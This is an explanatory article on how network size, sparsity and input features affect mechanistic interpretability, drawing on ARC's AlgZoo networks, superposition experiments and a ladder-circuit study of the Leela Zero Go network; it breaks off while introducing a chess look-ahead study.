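# Choosing a small or sparse model for interpretability research

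## What makes one neural network easier to analyse than another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure starts from random values and gradually adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The resulting network often works very well, but the people who trained it usually cannot explain how. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, examines the network's weights and intermediate values to find the steps that turn an input into an output.

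Some neural networks take far more work to analyse than others. Networks range from about ten parameters in the smallest examples in the literature to many billions in large language models.

### The parts of a network

Most networks process their input in layers of units. A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the unit's activation on that input. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 has an activation of 5 on the inputs 3 and 1. On the inputs 1 and 3 the sum is −1, so the activation is 0.

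Networks for images and board games usually have convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image or board, which produces a map of values called a channel. One layer can produce hundreds of channels. Language models are mostly transformers, which turn each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a long list of numbers. Researchers also call one coordinate of that list a channel. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately.

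Many networks of both families have residual connections. A block with a residual connection adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. If y<sub>i−1</sub> enters block i, and f<sub>i</sub> is the block's computation, then

y<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i−1</sub> + f<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>i−1</sub>).

A transformer keeps a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), describes the total at any layer as the encoded input plus everything the attention and MLP components have added so far. This helps an analyst ask how much each component contributed to the total. The components are still not independent, since each computes its addition from the total left by earlier ones.

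### What an explanation is, and how researchers test one

Explaining a behaviour means identifying the parts of the network that produce it and stating what each part computes and passes on. The explanation is usually a circuit. If the network is represented as a graph, with a node for each part and an edge for each connection between parts, a circuit is the subset of nodes and edges that the researcher claims carries out the behaviour. The researcher chooses what counts as a node. Many studies treat a whole attention head as one node. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller nodes, namely single neurons and channels, and treats every nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge.

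One well-known transformer circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C because C followed B earlier. At each position, a "previous-token" head writes some information about the preceding token, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, an "induction" head uses this information to attend to the position of C and copy that token. Barez and colleagues recount that these two kinds of head are sufficient for the behaviour in a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

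An explanation like that can be wrong, so researchers test it by interfering with the network. One method is ablation, which means switching a part off and can be done in several ways.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. If a unit normally sits near 5, the later layers may never have received a 0 from it, and some of the damage then comes from the oddness of the value.
- Mean ablation freezes the activation at its average over many inputs. This is usually gentler, although an average can be odd too: a unit that is always at either 0 or 10 averages 5.
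- Resampling ablation substitutes the activation that the same part had on some other input. The value is then one the part really takes, but the result depends on which other input the researcher drew.

Activation patching makes the same kind of substitution, with a deliberately chosen second input. Take two snippets of code that differ only in whether a string opens with a single or a double quotation mark. Run the network on both and store the activations. Then run it on the first snippet again, overwriting one part's activation with the stored value from the second. If the prediction switches to the other closing mark, that part carried information about the type of quote. In symbols, the effect of a set of parts S on input x is

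s<sub>S</sub>(x) = M(original run) − M(run with S overwritten),

where M is a score for the output, such as the margin by which the network prefers the right answer. Path patching applies the idea to a single edge, so that one receiving part gets the substituted value and all the others get the original.

With these tools a researcher can test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if ablating it makes the behaviour collapse, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

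Redundancy is a major reason some networks are hard to analyse, because it makes an ablation with no effect weak evidence that the removed part does nothing. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) tested a 110-layer image classifier by deleting its 54 residual blocks one at a time. Most deletions did not noticeably change performance, and only deleting the blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any single layer reduced performance to chance. But the residual network's error rose steadily as more blocks were deleted at once, which shows that the blocks were contributing to performance.

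### Nodes, connections and paths

The simplest argument for a small network is that it has fewer nodes and connections to examine. A chain of L layers with C channels each has L × C nodes. Any channel may feed any channel in the next layer, so each pair of neighbouring layers has C² possible connections. A network with 40 layers of 256 channels, about the size of a strong Go-playing network, has 10,240 nodes and 65,536 possible connections per pair, or about 2.6 million in total. Doubling the width to 512 channels doubles the nodes to 20,480 and quadruples the connections to 262,144 per pair. Doubling the depth instead doubles the nodes but only roughly doubles the total connections. A circuit is a subset of the nodes, so the number of candidate circuits grows faster than either count. Twenty nodes have about a million subsets, and each additional node doubles that number.

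Residual connections add more. Each block works on the running total, so it receives something from every earlier block and not just from its neighbour. Forty blocks form 780 such pairs, against 39 pairs of neighbours in a plain chain. Veit and colleagues count the routes from input to output by writing the recursion out. For three blocks,

y<sub>3</sub> = y<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>0</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(y<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>0</sub>)) + f<sub>3</sub>(y<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>0</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(y<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>0</sub>))).

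The four terms contain one, one, two and four paths, for a total of eight. Each path either passes through or skips each block, so L blocks give 2<sup>L</sup> paths, and forty blocks give about 1.1 trillion. Deleting one block removes half of the paths.

That figure overstates the difficulty at least somewhat. In the 54-block network, more than 95% of the paths pass through between 19 and 35 blocks, and the gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust the weights) shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it crosses. Veit and colleagues found that paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost none of the gradient. *On residual network depth* (2025) derives an explicit formula for all the paths, as a hierarchy that combines models of increasing complexity. But the gradient result is about training. Data also flows along the long paths when the trained network runs,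 so an analyst can't simply discard them.

Automated analysis scales to large networks better than human reading does. One automated method, ACDC, needs a separate run of the network for every edge it tests. A later method, edge attribution patching, uses a linear approximation to estimate the importance of all edges from two forward runs and one backward pass. Human reading has had no comparable speed-up. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. A smaller network is also not necessarily easier to analyse, since it may rely more on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that features share units.

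### How to measure ease of analysis

"Easier" can mean several things, and the measures in use do not always agree.

The number of candidate nodes is the crudest measure of how easy a network is to analyse, but it is available before any analysis begins. It depends on what the analyst counts as a node, because the same transformer has far fewer nodes when a whole attention head is one node than when each channel in the head is. It also doesn't measure how tangled the nodes are. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's January 2026 account of some very small networks, describes a network of 16 hidden units and 432 parameters that researchers could not fully explain despite substantial effort.

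The size of the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour is a closer measure of how much an analyst has to read. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, Gao and colleagues search for the fewest nodes that keep the network's loss (its error score) at a fixed target when every other node is set to its mean activation. They then count the remaining edges and take the geometric mean over the tasks. The result depends on the target, the type of ablation and the quality of the search; their own search left in some nodes of negligible effect, which they removed by hand. They rightly describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, since a circuit with ten edges gets the same score whether its units each stand for one concept or mix several unrelated ones.

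A more direct approach is to test people, for example by showing someone the images that most excite a unit and asking which of two new images will excite it more. Barez and colleagues define the general form of the score as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it, so 80% against 60% gives 0.2. The subtraction accounts for answers people could guess without the explanation. Such studies are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a subject specialist, and vice versa. A score for single units also leaves out how the units work together.

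Patching experiments can measure how much of an effect a proposed set of parts accounts for. Suppose the output score is 0 on one input and 4 on another, and patching the set from the second run into the first moves the score to 3. The set then recovers 75% of the difference. This percentage can exceed 100 (a patched score of 5 would give 125%) or fall below zero, and it becomes erratic when the two original scores are nearly equal. More importantly, it means little without the size of the set, since patching the entire network always recovers 100%.

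ARC sets the most demanding test. It treats an explanation of a network's good performance as an estimate of the network's accuracy, which the analyst must derive from the network's structure rather than by running it on examples. For a network that picks one of ten answers, "10%" is such an estimate, though a very poor one. ARC compares an estimate's error and the computation it takes with those of random sampling. Sampling is hard to beat because, for a network that is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random inputs give its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

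ARC has a stricter criterion for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up the surprise, in bits, of every unexplained coincidence that the explanation relies on and whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy once the explanation is given. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand by this standard has 32 parameters. The test does not measure human readability, and ARC acknowledges that "interpretability" is perhaps not the best word for its approach.

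### Size, input features and sparsity

A researcher can choose three properties of a network before the analysis starts. One is its size, in parameters.

A network's input also affects how easy it is to analyse. Some networks receive only the raw data, while others also receive engineered input features, which a hand-written program computes from that data. In Go, such a program might count the liberties of each group of stones (the empty points next to it) and supply the counts along with the board. The network then doesn't need to work out liberties itself, so a researcher may not find that computation in it.

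The remaining choice is how many weights are nonzero. Almost all are in a dense model, whereas a weight-sparse model sets most of them to exactly zero. The counting argument applies directly because each zero weight removes one possible connection. Between two neighbouring layers of 10,000 units, there are 100 million possible connections. Keeping 1 in 1,000, roughly the proportion in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, leaves 100,000, or an average of ten per unit.

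"Sparse" can describe a network's weights or its activations. Weight sparsity means that the same connections are absent whatever the input. Activation sparsity means that most units are at zero on a given input, though a different set may be at zero on the next, and the connections between them can all be present. Gao and colleagues impose weight sparsity along with mild activation sparsity, with 1 in 4 activations nonzero at each node location. As they made the weights sparser, activations in the residual stream also grew sparser.

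Mixture-of-experts models replace some layers with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. These models are often called sparse because most of their parameters are unused on any one token. Inside each expert, however, nearly every weight is nonzero, so an analyst faces the same tangle of connections as in any other dense layer. Gao and colleagues therefore class these models as dense, but they see promise in combining routing with sparse weights. They reason that a network that leaves many parameters out of each pass may be under less pressure to pack several computations into the same units.

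## Can a very small network be fully explained?

The 432-parameter network that researchers have not managed to explain fully belongs to AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that ARC released as a challenge to other researchers. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and ARC trained each one on a simple algorithmic task that large language models can do easily. ARC therefore considers fully understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

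### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7 the right answer is the third position. The networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Between steps a network keeps only the activations of its d hidden neurons, written h. For a list of n numbers x<sub>0</sub>, …, x<sub>n−1</sub>, the whole computation is

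h<sub>0</sub> = 0

h<sub>t+1</sub> = ReLU(W<sup>hh</sup>h<sub>t</sub> + W<sup>hi</sup>x<sub>t</sub>), for t = 0, …, n−1

scores = W<sup>oh</sup>h<sub>n</sub>.

W<sup>hi</sup> holds the d weights from the new number to the hidden neurons, W<sup>hh</sup> holds the d² weights between the hidden neurons, and W<sup>oh</sup> holds the n × d weights that turn the final activations into one score for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The total is d + d² + nd parameters, which gives 10, 32 and 432 for the three networks ARC describes in detail. ARC measured their accuracy on random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and built an improved version of each by hand.

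| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden neurons) |

The smallest hand-built version is simple enough to run on paper. All ten of its weights are +1 or −1. If a and b are the two hidden neurons and x is the number just read, each step replaces them with

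new a = ReLU(−a + b + x)

new b = ReLU(a − b − x).

At the end, the first position scores a − b and the second scores b − a.

For the input (3, 1), both neurons start at 0. Reading the 3 gives a = ReLU(3) = 3 and b = ReLU(−3) = 0. Reading the 1 gives a = ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and b = ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the 1.

This provably works for any two different numbers. After the first step, a − b equals x<sub>0</sub> whether x<sub>0</sub> is positive or negative. The second step gives a = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>) and b = ReLU(x<sub>0</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>), so the first position's score is x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>. That score is positive exactly when the second number is larger, which makes the first number the second-largest.

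### Two tests of an explanation

The trained 10-parameter network's weights have the same signs as the hand-built network's but less tidy sizes, and it gets roughly 1 input in 13,000 wrong. ARC wanted to derive that error rate from the weights. Because the network's only nonlinear function is the ReLU, the difference between the two scores is a linear function of the two input numbers within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, the sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the line where the numbers are equal. There the two coefficients match to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2<sup>11</sup>), so the network's dividing line is tilted very slightly away from the line of equality, and the network errs only when the numbers are nearly tied. The slivers between the two lines take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions in the plane,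 or 1 in 13,000, which agrees with the measured error rate.

This estimate easily beats random sampling, which is one of ARC's two tests. A few arithmetic operations gave the network's accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, and sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to do as well. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so for larger networks ARC makes many copies, adds enough random noise to their weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averages the squared error over the copies.

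Under surprise accounting, the stricter test, a check with two equally likely results adds one bit of surprise, and a match to 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup> adds 11 bits. ARC checked the signs of the ten weights and whether each of the four weights in W<sup>hh</sup> was larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude, which added 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four safe regions added another 4 bits, and the two near-matches added 22. The steps that follow by algebra added nothing, and the final calculation left almost nothing unexplained about the accuracy, so the total is about 40 bits.

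ARC counts this as a full understanding because selecting the network plausibly took about as many bits of optimisation, since training probably had to push the two pairs of coefficients close together. This estimate is a judgement, not a measurement. The firm upper limit is the space the weights take up, which would be 320 bits for ten weights stored at 32 bits each, so the comparison leaves a lot open to dispute even in the easiest case.

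Checking regions one at a time soon becomes infeasible because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Sixteen neurons over ten steps have 2<sup>160</sup> conceivable on-off patterns, although only some can occur. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, parts of the network that behave nearly alike, so that one check could cover several. This produced two estimates of the accuracy, which required different amounts of computation and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure of its understanding of this network than of the smallest one.

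### What the 432-parameter network computes

At 432 parameters ARC had to change its approach, and looked for neurons whose activations have a simple meaning. ARC numbers the sixteen hidden neurons from 0 to 15. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen, so it is possible to analyse them as a pair. With the small weights rounded to zero and the others to ±1, each step sets

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

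new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. If the list begins 2, 5, 3, the two neurons hold 0 and 2 after the first number, 2 and 3 after the second, and 5 and 0 after the third, so their sum is 2, then 5, then 5.

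Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 subtracts the new number from the running maximum, so in the example it holds 5 − 3 = 2 after the third number. Neuron 6 does the same with the older maximum in neuron 2, so its result leaves out the number just before the latest one. For the list 2, 5, 3, the maximum without the 5 is 3, and subtracting the latest number, 3, gives 0. Neuron 1 combines the other four to leave out the number one place further back. These leave-one-out maximums help with the task because the maximum of a list without its largest number is the second-largest number.

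ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. But that network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't contain a neuron-for-neuron copy of it. ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to anything in the hand-built design.

The five neurons above were the easy ones because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other eleven are more densely connected. ARC also rounded weights near 0 and ±1 to those values without tracking the resulting errors, which grow as the analysis moves on to more complicated neurons. ARC calls the explanation incomplete because nobody can use it to calculate that the network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC would consider an estimate that merely matched sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

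### Later attempts on the same network

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments under ARC's post on the forum LessWrong. The first found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 are nearly always close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how many steps ago the largest number appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance in those activations, though closer to 95% for some subsets. It describes what the neurons do, but the commenter could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this behavior. The commenter had not looked at ten of the neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the position of the second-largest number.

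The other reader, Martin Keane, got considerably further. He found that ablating almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so the eleven unexplained neurons contribute too. He also set all but the two largest numbers in each list to zero. On these simplified lists, the network is right every time and its behaviour is much easier to follow. Its hidden activations move along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size shifts the answer according to whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

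A participant in the thread asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. In response, he worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions. Those matrices are simple. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores, and when it comes second, one direction accounts for 87–93%.

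Keane was not sure that his analysis met the request, and it does not. His formula for the final activations contains only the two largest numbers. The network makes no mistakes when the other eight numbers are zero, so all of its errors on ordinary lists depend on numbers that the formula omits. The analysis is good evidence about how the network reaches its right answers, but it explains little about why the network is wrong 4.7% of the time.

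### Is ARC's standard the right one?

A numerical test reveals gaps that a description in words can hide. The account of neurons 2 and 4 is clear and persuasive, and without the test a reader might well think the five-neuron circuit explains most of what the network does. Knowing a good algorithm for the task isn't enough either, since the network may use a different one. For example, networks can learn different procedures for modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 = 1). According to a research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, some learn a procedure called the Clock, while others learn a less intuitive one called the Pizza or something more complex still.

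The standard also suits ARC's practical aim of estimating the probability of very rare and very bad behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>, so estimating it from random samples would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million samples in total. An explanation that covers 99% of a network's behaviour may not help with an event this rare.

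A full explanation of a network need not be readable by a person. ARC expects that it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and wants an algorithm to use it. Testing an explanation on a single number is also a weak check in principle, because the explanation could simply contain the right answer. To prevent this, ARC requires good estimates for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

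ARC's later work shows that passing the test can be very different from understanding a network in the ordinary sense. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with random weights. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts with a description of the distribution of possible inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the weights change that distribution, without running any inputs through the network. The description consists of the average of each activation, how the activations vary together, and optionally higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The averages at the last layer are the estimate of the network's expected output.

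On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Such a network has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the 432-parameter network that ARC could not explain. Its weights are random, so it contains no algorithm to discover. Wu and colleagues could estimate its average output because it is both random and wide. Each unit adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so its activations stay close to a bell curve, and the approximation improves as the width grows. They list narrow, very deep and trained networks as open problems, and the 432-parameter network is both narrow and trained.

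ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the same work, explains that trained networks are harder to handle because training can make particular higher-order terms important. The present method cannot identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to give the method some form of "advice" that is updated as training proceeds, but has not yet shown that this works. A contest ARC announced in June 2026 also uses random weights, in networks with eight hidden layers.

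Other small-network challenges have accepted less complete explanations. In Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*, solvers try to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a tiny network has learned for a task such as finding the maximum of a list. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* reports a solution, marked with an asterisk, to a puzzle by the researcher Stephen Casper about a small transformer. The solvers worked out how the network labels its inputs but did not recover the function that had produced the training labels, which they argue the network never learned.

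This looser standard is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what steps a network takes. By this standard, the 10-parameter network is solved, and Keane's spiral is real progress on the 432-parameter one. ARC's standard is better when the question is how often a network fails, especially when the failures are too rare to sample. ARC's result undermines the assumption that a few hundred parameters are few enough to explain completely with a moderate amount of work, but it does not show that researchers can learn nothing useful about a network with more than 32 parameters.

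### Why a smaller network can be harder to read

The gap between the 22 neurons of the hand-built network and the 16 of the trained one points to a more general problem, which is that making a network smaller does not make its task simpler. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the largest number came first". If the task calls for more features than the network has neurons, the network must either do without some of them or store them in superposition, with several features sharing the same neurons.

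A small example shows how superposition works and what it costs. Suppose a network has to store three features in two units. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120° apart:

feature A = (1, 0)

feature B = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored pair of values and that feature's direction, then applies a ReLU.

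If only A is active, the stored values are (1, 0). Reading A gives 1, and reading B or C gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. All three readings are correct. If A and B are both active, the stored values are (0.5, 0.87). Reading A gives 0.5, reading B gives −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, and reading C gives −1, which becomes 0. The output shows the right two features, but at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is 0.

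Superposition is worthwhile when features are rare, because they then seldom occur together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, and the features are recovered perfectly on the rest. Giving A and B a unit each would lose C every time. If each feature is active half of the time, 57% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two, and the readings are often wrong.

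The smaller network has fewer parts, but each one is harder to interpret. The first unit holds 1 when A is active and −0.5 when either B or C is, so a value of 0.5 could mean A at half strength, or A and B together. Neither unit can be interpreted on its own, because each responds to unrelated features. With three units, each feature could have had its own.

Training does produce arrangements like this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when every feature was always active. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored four, in opposite pairs, and eventually all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

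Keane's analysis suggests that superposition may contribute to the difficulty of explaining the 432-parameter network. The spiral that encodes position and the correction for the order of the two largest numbers lie in much the same few directions of the hidden state, so individual neurons contribute to both. That would help explain why almost every ablation does so much damage, and why a neuron-by-neuron reading stalled after the first five neurons. However, nobody has shown that superposition is the cause, and ARC does not attribute the difficulty to it.

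### Does adding neurons help?

If a shortage of neurons causes the sharing, wider networks should have less of it. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that adding neurons to each layer of their small networks made the neurons more monosemantic, though the larger networks took more compute to run. A monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Gao and colleagues later found a related benefit from widening language models while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed.

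Training affected how monosemantic a network became, as did width. Jermyn and colleagues could make a network more monosemantic without changing its size or loss by steering training towards a different solution. So two networks with the same number of parameters and equal performance can differ a good deal in how readable their neurons are.

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can share a neuron even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The random initial weights sometimes assign two features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Because a shortage of neurons doesn't cause it, there is no reason to expect a moderately wider network to be free of it.

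Widening a network gives researchers more units and connections to examine. This is worthwhile if the extra neurons replace a few units that each mix several meanings with many units that each have one. These experiments used artificial features that the researchers had defined in advance, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has such a list for a network trained on a real task, which makes it much harder to tell how wide the network needs to be.

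## How much has been explained in game-playing networks of different sizes?

Games let researchers study networks that solve a hard task while knowing a good deal about what those networks have to work out, because the rules are exact and a person can see which pieces on the board matter. Researchers have examined game-playing networks with about 1.3 million to 109 million parameters, roughly 3,000 to 250,000 times as many as ARC's 432-parameter network. At this scale, they usually study one behaviour or ask whether the network performs a particular kind of computation, rather than attempt a complete explanation.

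### A single tactic in a Go network

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. During a game, it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In 2023, researchers tried to explain part of the strongest version of the network, without the search. Given the recent positions, this network assigns a probability to each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board, plus passing) and estimates which player will win.

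The network has 40 residual blocks with 256 channels each. Every block contains two convolutional layers, and each of these has a 3 × 3 square of weights for every pair of input and output channels. The blocks therefore hold

40 × 2 × 9 × 256² = 47,185,920

weights. The rest of the network adds only about 1%.

The researchers considered Leela Zero's 47 million parameters manageable because an earlier study had found a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million. That circuit helps the model complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and Mary gave an apple to" with "John". The researchers also expected Go to reward general algorithms, because all the stones are alike and the board is large, so memorising particular positions should help less than in chess. They preferred Leela Zero to the stronger KataGo because KataGo receives hand-made inputs, including one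 about the tactic they wanted to study.

They did not expect to explain the whole network, which has about ten times as many parameters as InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier. Like the GPT-2 researchers, they looked for one narrow behaviour that seemed to require an algorithm, and chose the ladder.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying its last liberty (an empty point next to it). A ladder starts when the attacker leaves a group with a single liberty. The defender extends the group onto that point, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker takes one away. The moves repeat, and the stones form a staircase that runs diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the group.

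A ladder breaker is a defender's stone that already lies in the staircase's path. When the staircase reaches it, the defender in effect gains a turn and the group escapes. The attacker should therefore continue a ladder only if there is no breaker in its path, even many points away.

The researchers built 50 pairs of boards, each with the same ladder with and without a breaker, and always with the attacker to move. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. (These are geometric averages, since the researchers averaged the logarithms, which were −0.925 and −3.375.) They then ran the network on the board without a breaker while patching in activations from the board with one. The score for a patch was the share of the difference between the two boards that it recovered:

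effect = (log p<sub>patched</sub> − log p<sub>no breaker</sub>) / (log p<sub>breaker</sub> − log p<sub>no breaker</sub>).

The two logarithms differ by 2.45, so a patch that lowers the logarithm by half that amount, to −2.15, scores 50%. The probability of the ladder move is then about 12%.

### What the ladder study found and where it stopped

The researchers first found that a large part of the network is involved. When they patched one channel at a time through all 40 blocks, 152 of the 256 channels had an effect of at least 1%. With one node per channel in each block, the graph has 10,240 nodes, compared with 156 in the GPT-2 study, which used one node per attention head and one per MLP. The researchers did not search for a full circuit because they judged the search computationally infeasible and doubted that an enormous circuit with no clear meaning would be worth having.

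Patching revealed a narrow bottleneck near the start of the network. Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks (0 to 4) had an effect of 79.9%, equivalent to reducing the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%. Channel 118 has 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 activations in those five blocks, out of about 3.7 million across all blocks.

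The information also arrives about as early as it can. A 3 × 3 convolution carries information one point in each direction, so a block with two of them carries it two points. On one of the boards, the breaker was so far from the ladder that information about it needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder move. By block 4, the activations of channel 118 differed drastically between the two boards.

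However, channel 118 seems to respond to a stone that would break a ladder if there were one, and does not detect the ladder itself. When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that the ladder disappeared, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. How the network recognises ladders remains unexplained.

The researchers also tried to trace how channel 118 gets its values. Working backwards, they identified 154 important combinations of block and channel: 41 in block 0, 58 in block 1, 37 in block 2 and 18 in block 3. Patching only the paths through these recovered 31.5% of the total ladder effect, or about 40% of what channel 118 carries. Even this long list accounts for less than half of how one early channel forms, and it doesn't show what most of the parts compute.

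Some of these limits come from the network's size. A smaller network would have fewer nodes to test, which might have made the search for a full circuit feasible. The number of nodes matters here, not the number of parameters. GPT-2 small has about two and a half times as many parameters as Leela Zero, but researchers studied it using a graph about one sixty-sixth as large. They could do this because a transformer is divided into attention heads, whereas a convolutional network has no comparable unit between a single channel and a whole layer.

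A convolutional network doesn't automatically treat a rotated board like the original, so Leela Zero learned separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run. The detailed analysis covers only one direction, although preliminary work found a similar early channel for each of the others. It also used ladders of only two starting lengths, because the network was much worse at judging shorter and longer ones.

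It is also doubtful that Go would produce clean algorithms. An expert player who commented on the study pointed to known positions in which Leela Zero fails to recognise that a large group has only one liberty left, a mistake that a general procedure for counting liberties would not make. The player suspected that the network has instead learned many overlapping heuristics that almost always work, which would make a short explanation impossible whatever the network's size.

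The same commenter recalled that smaller versions of Leela Zero tended to respond fairly sensibly to input values that never occur in training, while some later and larger versions responded nonsensically. White receives extra points in Go to compensate for moving second, and two of Leela Zero's inputs indicate which player gets them. The untrained values were fractions, which represent a smaller bonus. This is only a recollection, and regular behaviour doesn't guarantee readable internals, but it suggests that the larger networks were less predictable outside their training data.

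The researchers had more success with the last few layers, which are simple enough to read directly from the weights. They found that the network stores information about whether to pass at the top edge of the board, and that activations in the third row from the bottom also contribute. From this they correctly predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a position with its most attractive moves in that row than in the same position rotated. The probability of passing was two to three times as high. Rotating the board changes nothing in the game, so no Go player would have expected this difference, which makes it good evidence for the explanation.

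### Looking ahead in a chess network

A larger network can be easier to study if the question suits its architecture. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. This network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, more than twice as many as Leela Zero. It plays well even without search. A bot that runs a slightly smaller version once per move has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs.

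The researchers wanted to know whether the network looks ahead, meaning that it represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. It could instead rely on shortcuts, such as a preference for any knight move that attacks two pieces at once. Answering this requires much less than a full circuit, because the question is only whether a type of computation exists.

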